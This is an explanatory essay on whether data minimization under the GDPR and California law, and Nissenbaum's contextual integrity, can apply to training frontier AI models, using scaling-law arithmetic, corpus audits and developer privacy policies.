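# Data Minimization and the Training of Frontier AI Models

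## What do data minimization and contextual integrity ask for, and how is a frontier model trained?

Data minimization is a principle of privacy law under which an organization may handle only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including information that anyone can read online. Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting where they shared it.

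Data minimization and contextual integrity are both older than frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Developers train these models on text copied from much of the public internet and, increasingly, on what users type into them. A good deal of that text is about people who have never dealt with the developer. Lawyers, regulators and engineers disagree about whether either idea can still be applied to training on that scale.

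### The legal rule

The best-known version of the rule is Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Processing means almost anything an organization can do with data, from collecting it to erasing it.

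The regulation does not define the three terms. The United Kingdom kept the same wording after it left the EU, and its regulator, the ICO, explains that data is adequate if it is sufficient for the purpose, relevant if it has a rational link to the purpose, and limited to what is necessary if the organization holds no more than the purpose needs. A recruitment agency that asks every applicant about health conditions that matter only for certain manual jobs collects irrelevant and excessive data from the office workers. An employer may record the blood groups of staff who do hazardous work in case of an accident, even if none ever happens, but has no such reason to record everyone else's. Adequacy can also require an organization to hold more data. A small club that grows large may need to know more about its members than it did at the start, and an organization that makes decisions about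 people from incomplete records can break the rule by holding too little.

Under a further necessity test in the GDPR's preamble, an organization should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. The European Commission advises companies to use anonymous data where they can. The Commission leaves it to the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data, to assess how much data it needs.

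Data minimization depends on the purpose of collection, so it is tied to a neighboring rule, purpose limitation. Controllers must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not go on to use it in incompatible ways. Under the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection*, a controller has to settle those purposes by the time it collects the data. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) explains the rules with the example of a pizza delivery. Delivering the pizza is a specific enough purpose for requesting an address, but "product development" would be too vague. The pizzeria may not ask about the customer's religion, since it can deliver the pizza without knowing. It also may not collect data just because the data might be useful one day.

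Before putting old data to a new use, a controller has to consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, the context of collection, what the people concerned reasonably expect, how sensitive their data is, and how the new use could affect them. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible purposes, subject to extra safeguards. Under storage limitation, a controller may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The pizzeria might keep an address for a few months so that a returning customer doesn't have to repeat it, but should not keep it indefinitely.

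The rule's international precursor is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980), a non-binding text from an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. It called for limits on the collection of personal data and for the data to be relevant to its purposes, but it didn't specify how strict the limits should be. The European Union's Data Protection Directive (1995) set a standard by requiring data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive". According to Hoofnagle et al., few companies complied, because the fines were so small. France's regulator fined Facebook 150,000 euros in 2017, the most it could impose.

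The GDPR brought much larger fines and replaced "not excessive" with "limited to what is necessary". The new phrase seems stricter, since a company can hold useful data that isn't excessive but that it doesn't need. *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025) calls the change linguistic rather than substantive. The paper comes from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, and its reading is convenient for companies with very large datasets. The meaning of "necessary" for a general-purpose model remains in dispute.

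California's version requires a business's handling of personal data to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the data, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context of collection. Regulations from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2026), also require the purpose to match what consumers reasonably expect, given their relationship with the business, the kind of data, its source and how clearly the business explained the purpose. Users of a flashlight app, for example, would not expect it to collect their location. A customer who pays for cloud storage may expect the company to use the stored files to repair faults in the service, but probably not to develop an unrelated facial recognition product. In both Europe and California, a business may not collect more data than a purpose requires, even if the person has consented to that purpose.

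### Nissenbaum's theory

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, started from surveillance in public, such as cameras, shopper cards and online data gathering. The leading theories of privacy were unsatisfactory for these cases because so much of the information collected was already in the open. She proposed judging the gathering and spread of information by the norms of the setting. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, summarized her article as describing two kinds of norms. Norms of appropriateness govern what is fitting to reveal in a setting. For example, a patient tells a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go afterwards.

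*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) makes the theory more exact by requiring five parameters to describe any flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person whom the information concerns), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). When a patient describes symptoms to a doctor, the patient is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, the symptoms are the information type, and confidentiality is the transmission principle. Other transmission principles include consent, notice, sale, legal compulsion and reciprocity. Nissenbaum objects to treating the subject's consent as the sole test of privacy, as many website notices do.

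Contextual integrity rejects the claim that "public is public" because public availability is only one circumstance of a flow and does not settle the other parameters. A street camera films people whom any passer-by could have seen, but it removes reciprocity, since those people can see a passer-by and cannot see who is watching the film. Court records were already open to the public when they were kept on paper in a courthouse. Putting the same documents online changes who receives them and the terms of access. Other shoppers can look into someone's cart, but that does not mean a data broker may compile the contents of everyone's.

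An information flow that departs from established norms is presumed to be a violation, but the presumption can be overturned, since otherwise the theory would rule out useful new practices along with harmful ones. Nissenbaum therefore compares the new practice with the old by considering three things: the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. In health care, patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which makes medicine less effective for everyone. The purposes of health care can also override a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials regardless of whether the patient agrees.

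Critics can reply that norms become established because they suit the powerful. Nissenbaum grants that this may be true and hopes the three-part weighing will expose such norms. Relying on established norms is also a problem for AI, where many practices are too new to have settled norms for comparison. In those cases she would map the flow of information and go straight to the weighing, which depends heavily on the judgment of whoever does it.

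Nissenbaum explicitly declines to equate privacy with data minimization. A regulator applying minimization asks how much data the controller's purpose requires. Under contextual integrity, what matters is where the information came from, who receives it and on what terms, and the amount need not matter. A priest who repeats one confession to an outsider does wrong even though he passes on very little information. Few people consider it a breach of privacy when a tax authority collects records of an entire population's earnings.

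Minimization addresses some problems that contextual integrity can miss, such as a clinic keeping its own patients' records for decades after it has stopped needing them. The purpose of a use is not a separate parameter among contextual integrity's five. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add it, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. The GDPR's compatibility test and California's regulations already depend partly on context and reasonable expectations.

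### How developers make and run a model

To collect training data, a developer first runs a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves copies of what it finds. The developer may add books, licensed archives and other collections. This material contains a large amount of personal data, in biographies, news reports, personal blogs, comments and posts in which people write about their relatives. Most of the people concerned do not know about the crawling. The raw copies stay in storage until somebody deletes them.

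Engineers then clean the collected text by stripping out menus and advertisements, removing duplicates and discarding text they judge worthless or harmful. They may also mask identifiers, which means detecting names or phone numbers and replacing them with placeholders. This produces a second, smaller body of text, which the developer can keep alongside the raw copies.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that came next and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a very large set of numbers, with no entry for a given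 person that an engineer could look up and erase. Most of the text leaves only a diffuse trace in the weights, but a model can memorize particular passages well enough to reproduce them.

A pretrained model continues text and is not yet much of an assistant. To make it one, the developer fine-tunes it on a smaller, selected set of material, such as example answers and human ratings of its replies. Some of this material may come from users' conversations, so personal data can enter during fine-tuning as well as pretraining. The personal data in conversations tends to be more private, because people tell assistants things they would not put on a web page.

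Once the model is deployed for use, its weights ordinarily stay fixed while it answers. The software gives it a text called the context, which contains the user's question, the conversation so far, and perhaps an uploaded file or pages from a web search. Information about a person can therefore reach an answer from either the weights or the context. The company may log the exchange and later use it for more fine-tuning.

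Some assistants also have agent memory, information that the software stores outside the weights and puts back into the context in later sessions. If a user mentions a divorce in March, the assistant may take it into account in June. Memory can also hold details about other people if the user talks about them or lets the assistant read email.

*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of minimization techniques in machine learning, lists six points where an outsider or an untrustworthy insider could access the data. They are the training data before and after cleaning, the data users submit before and after processing, the stored copies, and the trained model. A safeguard applied earlier requires trusting fewer people. If personal data never leaves the user's device, nobody later in the process can expose it, whereas a safeguard built into the model's training assumes that everyone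 who handled the data earlier was trustworthy.

### One forum post under both tests

Suppose a woman joins an online forum for people with multiple sclerosis. She writes under her own name that fatigue has begun to affect her work. Anyone can read the forum without an account. A crawler copies the page, and a developer trains a model on it. Two years later, a recruiter asks an assistant built on that model about her by name, wanting to know what sort of employee she would be, and the answer mentions her illness.

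Minimization has to be applied separately to each controller and purpose. The forum's operator needs the post because the forum exists to let patients talk to each other. If the operator later licensed its archive to an AI developer, that new use would have to pass the compatibility test and would probably fail. Peer support has little to do with training a commercial model, the post's author would be unlikely to expect this use, and health data is among the special categories that the GDPR protects most strictly.

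A developer that crawls the forum is a controller with a purpose of its own. "Improving our services" would not be specific enough, but training a model that can discuss medical questions comes closer. The post is relevant to that purpose, since patients describe fatigue in ways that textbooks do not. Whether it is necessary depends on whether one tests the single post or the whole collection. The model would turn out almost the same without her post, which suggests that the developer does not need it, but the same is true of nearly every page in the collection, and the developer cannot remove them all. Keeping her name is difficult to defend as necessary, because it teaches the model nothing about the disease and the developer could have masked it during cleaning. If she deletes the post from the forum, the developer still has its raw and cleaned copies, and must justify keeping them under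 the principle of storage limitation.

Answering the recruiter is a further act of processing. It resembles the ICO's example of an agency that asked office workers health questions. The illness is not relevant to the job, so there is little need to ask whether processing it is necessary.

For contextual integrity, the story contains three flows.

| Parameter | The post | The crawl | The answer |
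|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The author | The forum's website | The company running the assistant |
| Recipient | Other patients and forum readers | An AI developer | A recruiter |
| Subject | The author | The author | The author |
| Information type | Illness and its effect on work | The same, as training text | The same, as a judgment on an employee |
| Transmission principle | Mutual support among people who share their own stories | Copying without notice or anything in return | Disclosure on request, without her knowledge |

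The crawl changes the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle, so there is a presumption against it, even though the page was always public. Weighing its benefits and harms could still favor the crawl. Other people with the disease may get better answers because the model has learned from patients. But members who discover that companies are collecting their posts may write less frankly or leave, and the forum then fails at its purpose, much as medicine does when patients lie to their doctors. The outcome depends heavily on what the model retains. If the developer masks her name and the weights retain only general patterns in how patients talk about fatigue, almost no information about her reaches anyone.

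The recruiter's case is much clearer. Employers have an interest in the health of the people they hire, and Nissenbaum counts it among the interests to weigh, but a patient forum can hardly serve patients if employers can read it through an intermediary. The inappropriate flow is a single sentence, and a developer that halved its training data but happened to keep this page might still have produced it. Leaving the page out of training would not be enough either if the assistant can search the web, because the post is still public and the assistant can retrieve it when the recruiter asks.

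## Why do developers want so much data, and how much of it is personal?

Even if a developer cannot show that it needs any particular page, it may still argue that it needs the whole collection. Its main evidence is the scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training text.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, as engineers call the weights when they count them, and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The team fitted this formula to the results:

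L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the team estimated from its training runs.

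Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of E, because no one can predict exactly what a writer will write next. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of text. Both exponents are well below one (α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28), so these terms shrink slowly, and each doubling of the text lowers the loss by less than the doubling before it.

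At the time, developers spent most of their extra computing power on larger models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.05 and a text penalty of 0.22. With the same computing budget, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is higher, at 0.09, but its text penalty is only 0.14, which gives a lower total. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The team concluded that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, which meant they needed far more text than they had been using.

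The constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the position and color of dots on a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting software had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team confirmed, and rounding in the published paper added to the error. In the refit, β is 0.37, so the text penalty shrinks faster as a corpus grows. The refit still supports the advice to scale size and text together. Researchers are still revising the formula itself. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that cut the error in extrapolating to more text by over half on one large collection of training runs.

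### What a 5% cut would cost

Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens, as Meta had for Llama 3 in 2024, and removes 5% at random. The unrounded values in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit are B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. Before the cut, the text penalty is 410.7/(15 trillion)^0.2849, or 0.0724. After the cut, it is 0.0735, so the loss rises by about 0.001.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the total predicted loss is about 1.85, which corresponds to a typical probability of 15.71% for the correct token. The cut would lower that to 15.69%. The developer could offset this by making the model about 4% larger. Under the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the increase in loss is even smaller, about 0.0006. Both figures are rough because 15 trillion tokens is thirty times the largest amount of text used in the experiments, and the formula assumes that a model is trained on each token only once.

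A developer's need for trillions of tokens does not prove that it needs personal data. If 5% of the corpus were personal, leaving it out would have little effect on the total volume of data.

The weakness of the argument is that loss is an average and the formula treats all tokens as interchangeable. Suppose the surname of a small town's mayor comes up once in every million tokens, and the probability the model assigns to it drops from 50% to 0.1%. The model will now almost never produce the name, but its average loss has risen by only 0.000006. Matching the effect of the 5% cut would take about 170 such gaps per million tokens. A model could therefore get much worse at a dialect, or at facts about all but the most famous people, with little change in its loss.

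### How much text is left

Language datasets have grown by a factor of 3.7 per year, according to the research group Epoch AI. The dataset for OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 370 billion tokens in 2020, and the one for Alibaba's Qwen3 had 36 trillion in April 2025. Growth seems to have slowed since then, at least among developers that publish their figures. The dataset for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 33 trillion tokens. At the old rate, the largest datasets would have passed 100 trillion by the spring of 2026.

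Developers may want so much data partly because good text is running short. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public, human-written text at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They excluded text too poor for training and allowed for developers using the same text several times. If the trends of 2024 continued, they expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

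In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It revised that estimate because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models can train on the same text several times without much harm.

Developers now rely heavily on both findings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which only 13.7 trillion were distinct. Its developers used their code and scientific text more than twice on average, but left unused at least 0.48 trillion tokens of multilingual web text they had already collected. Web pages supplied only 40% of the training tokens. A developer short of raw text would be unlikely to have made these choices. The code and scientific text also probably contain less about people's private lives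 than the web does.

Developers can also use more computing power to make up for a shortage of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if corpora stopped growing at 300 trillion tokens, developers could still improve their models by making them larger. The gain could equal that from up to a hundredfold increase in computing power with a matching increase in text. Another substitute is synthetic text, which other models write. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues considered it reliable only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, but developers have since produced trillions of synthetic tokens for pretraining, including general web-style text.

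Developers still want more text. DeepSeek more than doubled its corpus between its V3 model of December 2024 and V4. But developers increasingly seek particular kinds of text, and one that already sorts its material by quality and subject is less able to claim that it must use web text indiscriminately.

### How much of it is personal

The Pile, a public text collection from 2020, contains 383 billion tokens from web pages, research papers, video subtitles and other sources. Subramani, Ghate and Diab searched all of it for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify a device's internet connection) (*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, 2026). Their software looked for patterns of characters, so it produced many false matches. For example, 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, looks like a Dallas phone number.

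To correct for such errors, the researchers checked a sample of 1,750 detections by hand. They estimated that the Pile holds 12.6 million real email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and about 278,000 North American phone numbers. They did not estimate how many identifiers the software had missed.

That is roughly one identifier for every 22,000 tokens. If each took up ten tokens, masking them all would affect less than 0.05% of the text, so the need for large amounts of data gives developers almost no reason to keep them. But the researchers did not count names, home addresses or anything people had written about their lives.

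In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) looked for a wider range of material in DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. Their figures cannot be applied to text corpora, but the images and captions come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web that is also a standard source of training text. The team examined a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million images and captions. They used software to flag likely cases, then checked those by eye.

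The researchers counted résumés cautiously. A keyword search produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 remained after they discarded illegible images, templates and obvious fakes. They counted only those they could match to someone's public profile or a news story on at least three details, such as job title, city and university. This left 168, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 in the whole collection. The true number is probably higher, since the method excludes job seekers without a public profile.

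Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, a religion or a criminal record. Others gave the phone numbers of referees or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The sample also contained passports, credit cards and a picture of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. The collection's curators had used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million of them.

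By April 2025, 21% of the image links in the sample no longer worked. In about a fifth of these cases, the website refused access, though the captions were still in the collection.

Collections like this are also widely shared. Users have downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of the text model's 12.5 trillion training tokens came from datasets published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. If a publisher leaves someone's details in such a dataset, those details can end up in the training data of many models whose developers never visited the original page. One careful publisher could also clean the text for all of those developers.

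No one has established what share of a modern corpus is personal data in the legal sense. Phone numbers are easy to count, but the legal definition also covers a news report about a mayor or a forum post that a reader could trace to its author. In Hong and colleagues' sample, software flagged possible names in about a tenth of the captions, although many of the flags were errors. The share of personal data is almost certainly far above the 0.05% that identifiers account for, but outsiders cannot measure it when developers keep their corpora secret.

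### What the personal data contributes

A general-purpose model needs some personal data. Without any, it could not name a current head of government or discuss a living novelist's books. Such people appear on many pages. About 113,000 entries in Hong and colleagues' sample mention celebrities, and Donald Trump appears more than twice as often as anyone else. The need for information about public figures is a good reason to keep news and encyclopedias in the corpus, but a poor reason to keep the résumé of a private person who appears on one page.

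Knowledge about people is also partly separable from other abilities. DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on nearly the same amount of text, but one has 1.6 trillion parameters and the other 284 billion. The smaller model did worse on tests of factual knowledge but about as well on reasoning tasks when given more time to reason. Model size seems to matter more for storing facts than for reasoning. A developer might therefore give up much of a model's knowledge about obscure people without making it worse at mathematics, and have it look up public figures on the web. DeepSeek did not test this, since it varied the size of the model and not the share of personal data.

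It is harder to judge how much personal writing helps with conversation. Forum threads and comments show how people explain a problem, complain or comfort each other, which encyclopedias do not. An assistant trained without such posts might well be worse at talking to someone who has just received a diagnosis. That is a reason to keep the posts, but not their authors' names. In a comparable test with pictures for DataComp CommonPool, models trained on blurred and unblurred faces performed similarly on benchmarks, although the blurring software missed many faces, which weakens the comparison.

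The need for data is strongest in languages with little text. *Arkios* (2026), which describes a model for English and Nepali, reports finding only 4.18 billion distinct tokens of usable public Nepali and calls this the binding constraint on the model's Nepali ability. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, removing 5% of a corpus that small raises the loss by about 0.011, ten times as much as in the earlier example. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the formula was not designed for Nepali or for text repeated many times in training. Still, a filter that discards every page containing a person's name would do much more damage in Nepali than in English. Masking the name and keeping the rest of the page would do less damage.

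### From the public web to users' conversations

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on private messages at scale, because of legal obstacles and because the messages are split among rival companies' platforms. Conversations with assistants avoid the second problem because the developer already has them. The developer also writes the terms under which people use the service.

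These conversations could supply a large amount of training data. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025. If each typed 1,000 tokens (about 800 words) a week, they would produce about 36 trillion tokens a year, as much as the entire Qwen3 training corpus. Much of this text would be repetitive, but developers could learn from it what people want from an assistant and where its answers fail.

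King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied 28 policies and help pages from six American developers. The documents date from May 2025, but the Stanford team also considered a change Anthropic announced that August. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, the evidence was a notice in the chatbot, because the company's privacy policy did not mention AI training. Companies revise these terms often, so the table describes only 2025.

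| Company | Offers a way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Trains on data from its other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Not specified |
| Google | Yes, but without a clear route | No | Yes |
| Meta | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. Under its new terms, it trains on the chats unless the consumer opts out, and it keeps them for five years instead of thirty days. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, but for three years if a human reviewer had seen them. Even the companies marked "No" in the table appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

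Some companies also used material that people had given them for other reasons. Meta used posts, photos and captions from its social networks, though not private messages. Microsoft used data from its search engine, its news site and people's interactions with advertisements. Under contextual integrity, training on a family photo that someone posted for friends gives the photo a new recipient and a new purpose, even if it never leaves the company.

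The policies described little minimization. Microsoft was the only one of the six to describe removing names, phone numbers and other identifying details from chats before training. Google asked users not to enter confidential information, which leaves minimization to them. The purpose stated in Amazon's notice was to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models", which is about as broad as the "product development" that would be too vague for the pizzeria.

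Most of the companies treated business customers differently. OpenAI, for instance, did not train on an organization's data unless the organization opted in. If a developer can do without its business customers' conversations, its case for needing everyone else's is weaker. It could reply that it can do without the business data only because consumers supply so much, but then it would have to show how much consumer data it needs.

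## What does "limited to what is necessary" mean for a general-purpose model?

Under the law, whether data is necessary depends on the purpose it is used for. A recruitment agency can tell which facts about an applicant it needs because it knows what the job involves. The developer of a general-purpose model, however, wants it to answer medical questions, draft contracts, write code and keep up a conversation, and hopes for uses that nobody has thought of yet. Almost any page of text might help with one of these, so it is hard to name a page that the developer does not need.

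The problem predates chatbots. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) studied recommender systems, which predict what films or shops a person will like. They conceded that every data point might improve such a system a little, in which case their version of the minimization rule would not reduce collection.

### "Necessary" does not mean "small"

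The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, whose funders include more than 85 member companies, argues that necessity does not set a particular volume of data. In its view, a very large collection can be lawful as long as "each data point serves a legitimate and necessary purpose", and even a single item of personal data is excessive if the purpose does not require it.

Regulators accept much of this. According to the Centre's summary of their guidance, the French data protection authority (CNIL) allows large volumes of training data but expects developers to select and clean the data and estimate how much they need. The authorities in Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein say that minimization does not in itself require using less data, and that a developer may need large datasets to keep a system from treating some groups unfairly.

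The CNIL also refused a pharmaceutical company's request for the records of every active patient at the medical centers in its prostate cancer research project. Most of those patients did not have the disease, and the CNIL found the scale of the request disproportionate. It could make that judgment because the research had a narrow purpose, which separated the relevant patients from the rest. The Centre admits that a "main purpose" is difficult to define for AI systems with many uses.

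The Centre proposes a necessity test in five steps. A developer would define its purpose and how it will measure success, explain why less intrusive methods fall short, show that it needs this amount of data, limit how long it keeps the data, and make someone responsible for reviewing all this. To justify the amount, the developer would have to report how performance changes when the dataset shrinks and whether the returns from more data flatten.

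A developer could answer some of these demanding questions by training small models on reduced datasets. But the Centre also argues that nobody can reliably predict which data will matter, and that regulators should therefore be more flexible about pretraining than about later stages. A developer could use that argument to avoid the test's hardest step. Developers also can't check the condition about "each data point" individually for trillions of tokens, so in practice they would have to justify kinds of data.

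### A purpose that excuses everything

Critics of large-scale collection think the wide purpose is itself the violation. Hoofnagle and colleagues point out that the GDPR kept purpose limitation even though many big data enthusiasts wanted to abolish it, and that the minimization rule is incompatible with many big data business models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same criticism to training corpora, which developers assemble for purposes no one specified at collection and make larger than any single purpose requires. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog go further in *The Great Scrape*, contending that scraping, the automated copying of web pages, violates nearly all the key principles of privacy law, including purpose specification and data minimization, and that the public availability of the data does not justify it.

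The legal argument behind this criticism is that specifying a purpose is only useful if it rules something out. If "training a general-purpose model" rules out nothing, the developer has not specified a purpose, and a regulator has no standard for judging what is necessary. Biega and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about recommender systems. They write that "improving user experience" is generally too vague and question whether even "personalization" can be a purpose under the GDPR.

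If this argument were right, every general-purpose model trained on personal data would be unlawful in the European Union, however carefully the developer had filtered its corpus, because no honest description of such a model is narrow. European regulators have not gone that far. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, tells those authorities in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) to expect "a certain degree of detail" about a model's purpose. A developer might describe the type of model, its expected functions, whether it will be sold or used internally, and whether the aim is research or commerce.

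Describing a model's purpose as conversation and programming rules out some data, such as a private person's phone number, which the model doesn't need. But it rules out very few whole pages, so it limits what a developer may keep from a page more than which pages it may copy.

### Category by category

The EDPB also holds that the "amount" of data includes "the types, categories and level of detail" as well as the volume, in a passage quoted in *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022). On this reading, a developer has to justify each category of personal data separately, whatever the size of the whole corpus. The developer could justify including news reports about a head of government, but not private phone numbers. The forum post about multiple sclerosis could be included for its description of fatigue, but without its author's name.

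This is the most workable of the competing interpretations, because a developer can test whether a category of data is necessary by removing it, training a small model on what remains and comparing the results. The comparison of blurred and unblurred faces in DataComp CommonPool was a test of this kind.

The weakness of testing necessity by category is that someone has to draw the categories. "Forum posts" might pass where "named people's accounts of their illnesses" would not, and a developer that draws its categories widely enough ends up with "web text", which always passes. Free text also doesn't come sorted into categories, and one post can contain a diagnosis, a joke and a daughter's name. Even for tidier data, Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* that the law doesn't settle whether minimization obliges a controller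 to replace names with codes, or whether a controller must prefer ordinary data to sensitive data.

### Stopping when performance levels off

Computer scientists have tried to avoid these arguments by turning the purpose into a number. Biega and colleagues let a system's performance stand for its purpose. Suppose a recommender uses k ratings from each user. Their rule is to choose the smallest k for which

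average over users of (quality with all the data − quality with k ratings) ≤ λ

where λ is the loss of quality that the service can tolerate. A stricter version requires the loss to stay below λ for every single user.

They tested this on film ratings from about 2,500 people. They gave the recommender the full histories of 70% of these people and only a few ratings from each of the others. When they gave it 15 randomly chosen ratings per person for this second group, withholding 79% of a person's data on average, one algorithm's typical error rose from 0.818 to 0.828 on a scale from half a star to five stars, and another's rose from 0.915 to 0.963.

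These losses look tiny partly because people's ratings are so alike, with 61% of them at 3, 3.5 or 4. Some individuals also had substantial losses that don't show up in the averages. A service that had to protect every user from a drop in quality could withhold much less data.

Shanmugam and colleagues turned the idea into a rule for when to stop collecting data. Their system collects data in batches, retrains the model after each one, and fits a curve to the results. It stops collecting once the curve's slope falls below a chosen threshold. Performance is usually poor when there is too little data, then improves steadily, and eventually barely improves as more data is added. The team argues that a controller could hardly call further collection necessary in that last phase.

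In one test on ratings of local businesses, the ideal stopping point came after about 41% of the available data. The tested method stopped at 42%. A conventional curve with a single exponent overestimated the benefit of more data and would have put the stopping point at 61%.

Developers of frontier models already fit curves like these, so part of the method transfers easily, but the threshold for stopping collection does not. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss keeps falling as the corpus grows. Adding a trillion tokens to a corpus of 1.5 trillion lowers the loss by about 0.019, and adding them to a corpus of 15 trillion lowers it by about 0.0013. If a regulator required each additional trillion tokens to reduce the loss by at least 0.005, collection would stop at about 5.5 trillion tokens. If the minimum were 0.001, it would stop at about 19 trillion.

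The GDPR gives no reason to prefer either figure. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest consulting users' preferences, or setting the threshold low enough that the service does not suffer. That makes sense when the people who supply the data also use the service. But many of the people whose data is in a web corpus never dealt with the developer, and they may gain nothing from a better model.

The curve also measures only the value of text in general. To show that personal data is necessary, a developer would have to vary that data and hold the rest of the corpus fixed.

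Shanmugam and colleagues warn that a company acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that requires a lot of personal data. A language model developer can make the same choice in good faith, since Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text, outperformed Gopher. A developer can also compensate for using less text by training a larger model.

How much data is "necessary" therefore depends on how much the developer is willing to spend on computing. According to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, the CNIL holds that a developer with several ways to reach the same result should prefer the one that uses the least personal data. Applied strictly, this principle would favor larger models trained on less text, with the developer paying for the extra computing.

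### Fewer records or less detail

A controller can minimize by dropping whole records, which Staab and colleagues call horizontal minimization, or by keeping less detail in each record, which they call vertical minimization. (Terminology varies between papers. Shanmugam and colleagues use "depth" for the amount of data, while some other researchers use it for the level of detail.) Dropping records protects only the people in them. It can leave the people in the remaining records worse off, because a developer that trains for just as long on a smaller dataset repeats each record more often, which makes memorization more likely.

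*Only What's Necessary* (Aslam, Ray and colleagues, 2026) shows how well measurement can work when a system has one job, in this case detecting unusual events in surveillance video. The team kept fewer frames and removed backgrounds, masked regions or blurred details within them. For every setting, they measured how well one model could still detect unusual events and how well another could infer private attributes such as gender and skin tone. They could then discard any setting that was no better than another on any measure and worse on at least one. To choose among the remaining settings, someone still has to decide how much accuracy a gain in privacy is worth.

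For a general-purpose model, the developer would have to make that comparison for thousands of tasks, including some that do not exist yet. But the developer can remove details that are useless for everything the model might reasonably do, such as private phone numbers, without settling on a narrower purpose. Whether to mask a name is harder to judge, because the name of a living novelist is useful and the name of a patient on a forum is not.

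Measuring only performance also leaves out privacy, which *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh et al., 2024) treats as the rule's implicit aim. The paper measures whether someone who obtained the reduced dataset could reconstruct the missing information or identify the people in it. Aslam and colleagues summarize the results as showing that reducing the volume of data does not guarantee more privacy. For example, halving a web corpus would not protect the woman who wrote the forum post if her page stayed in.

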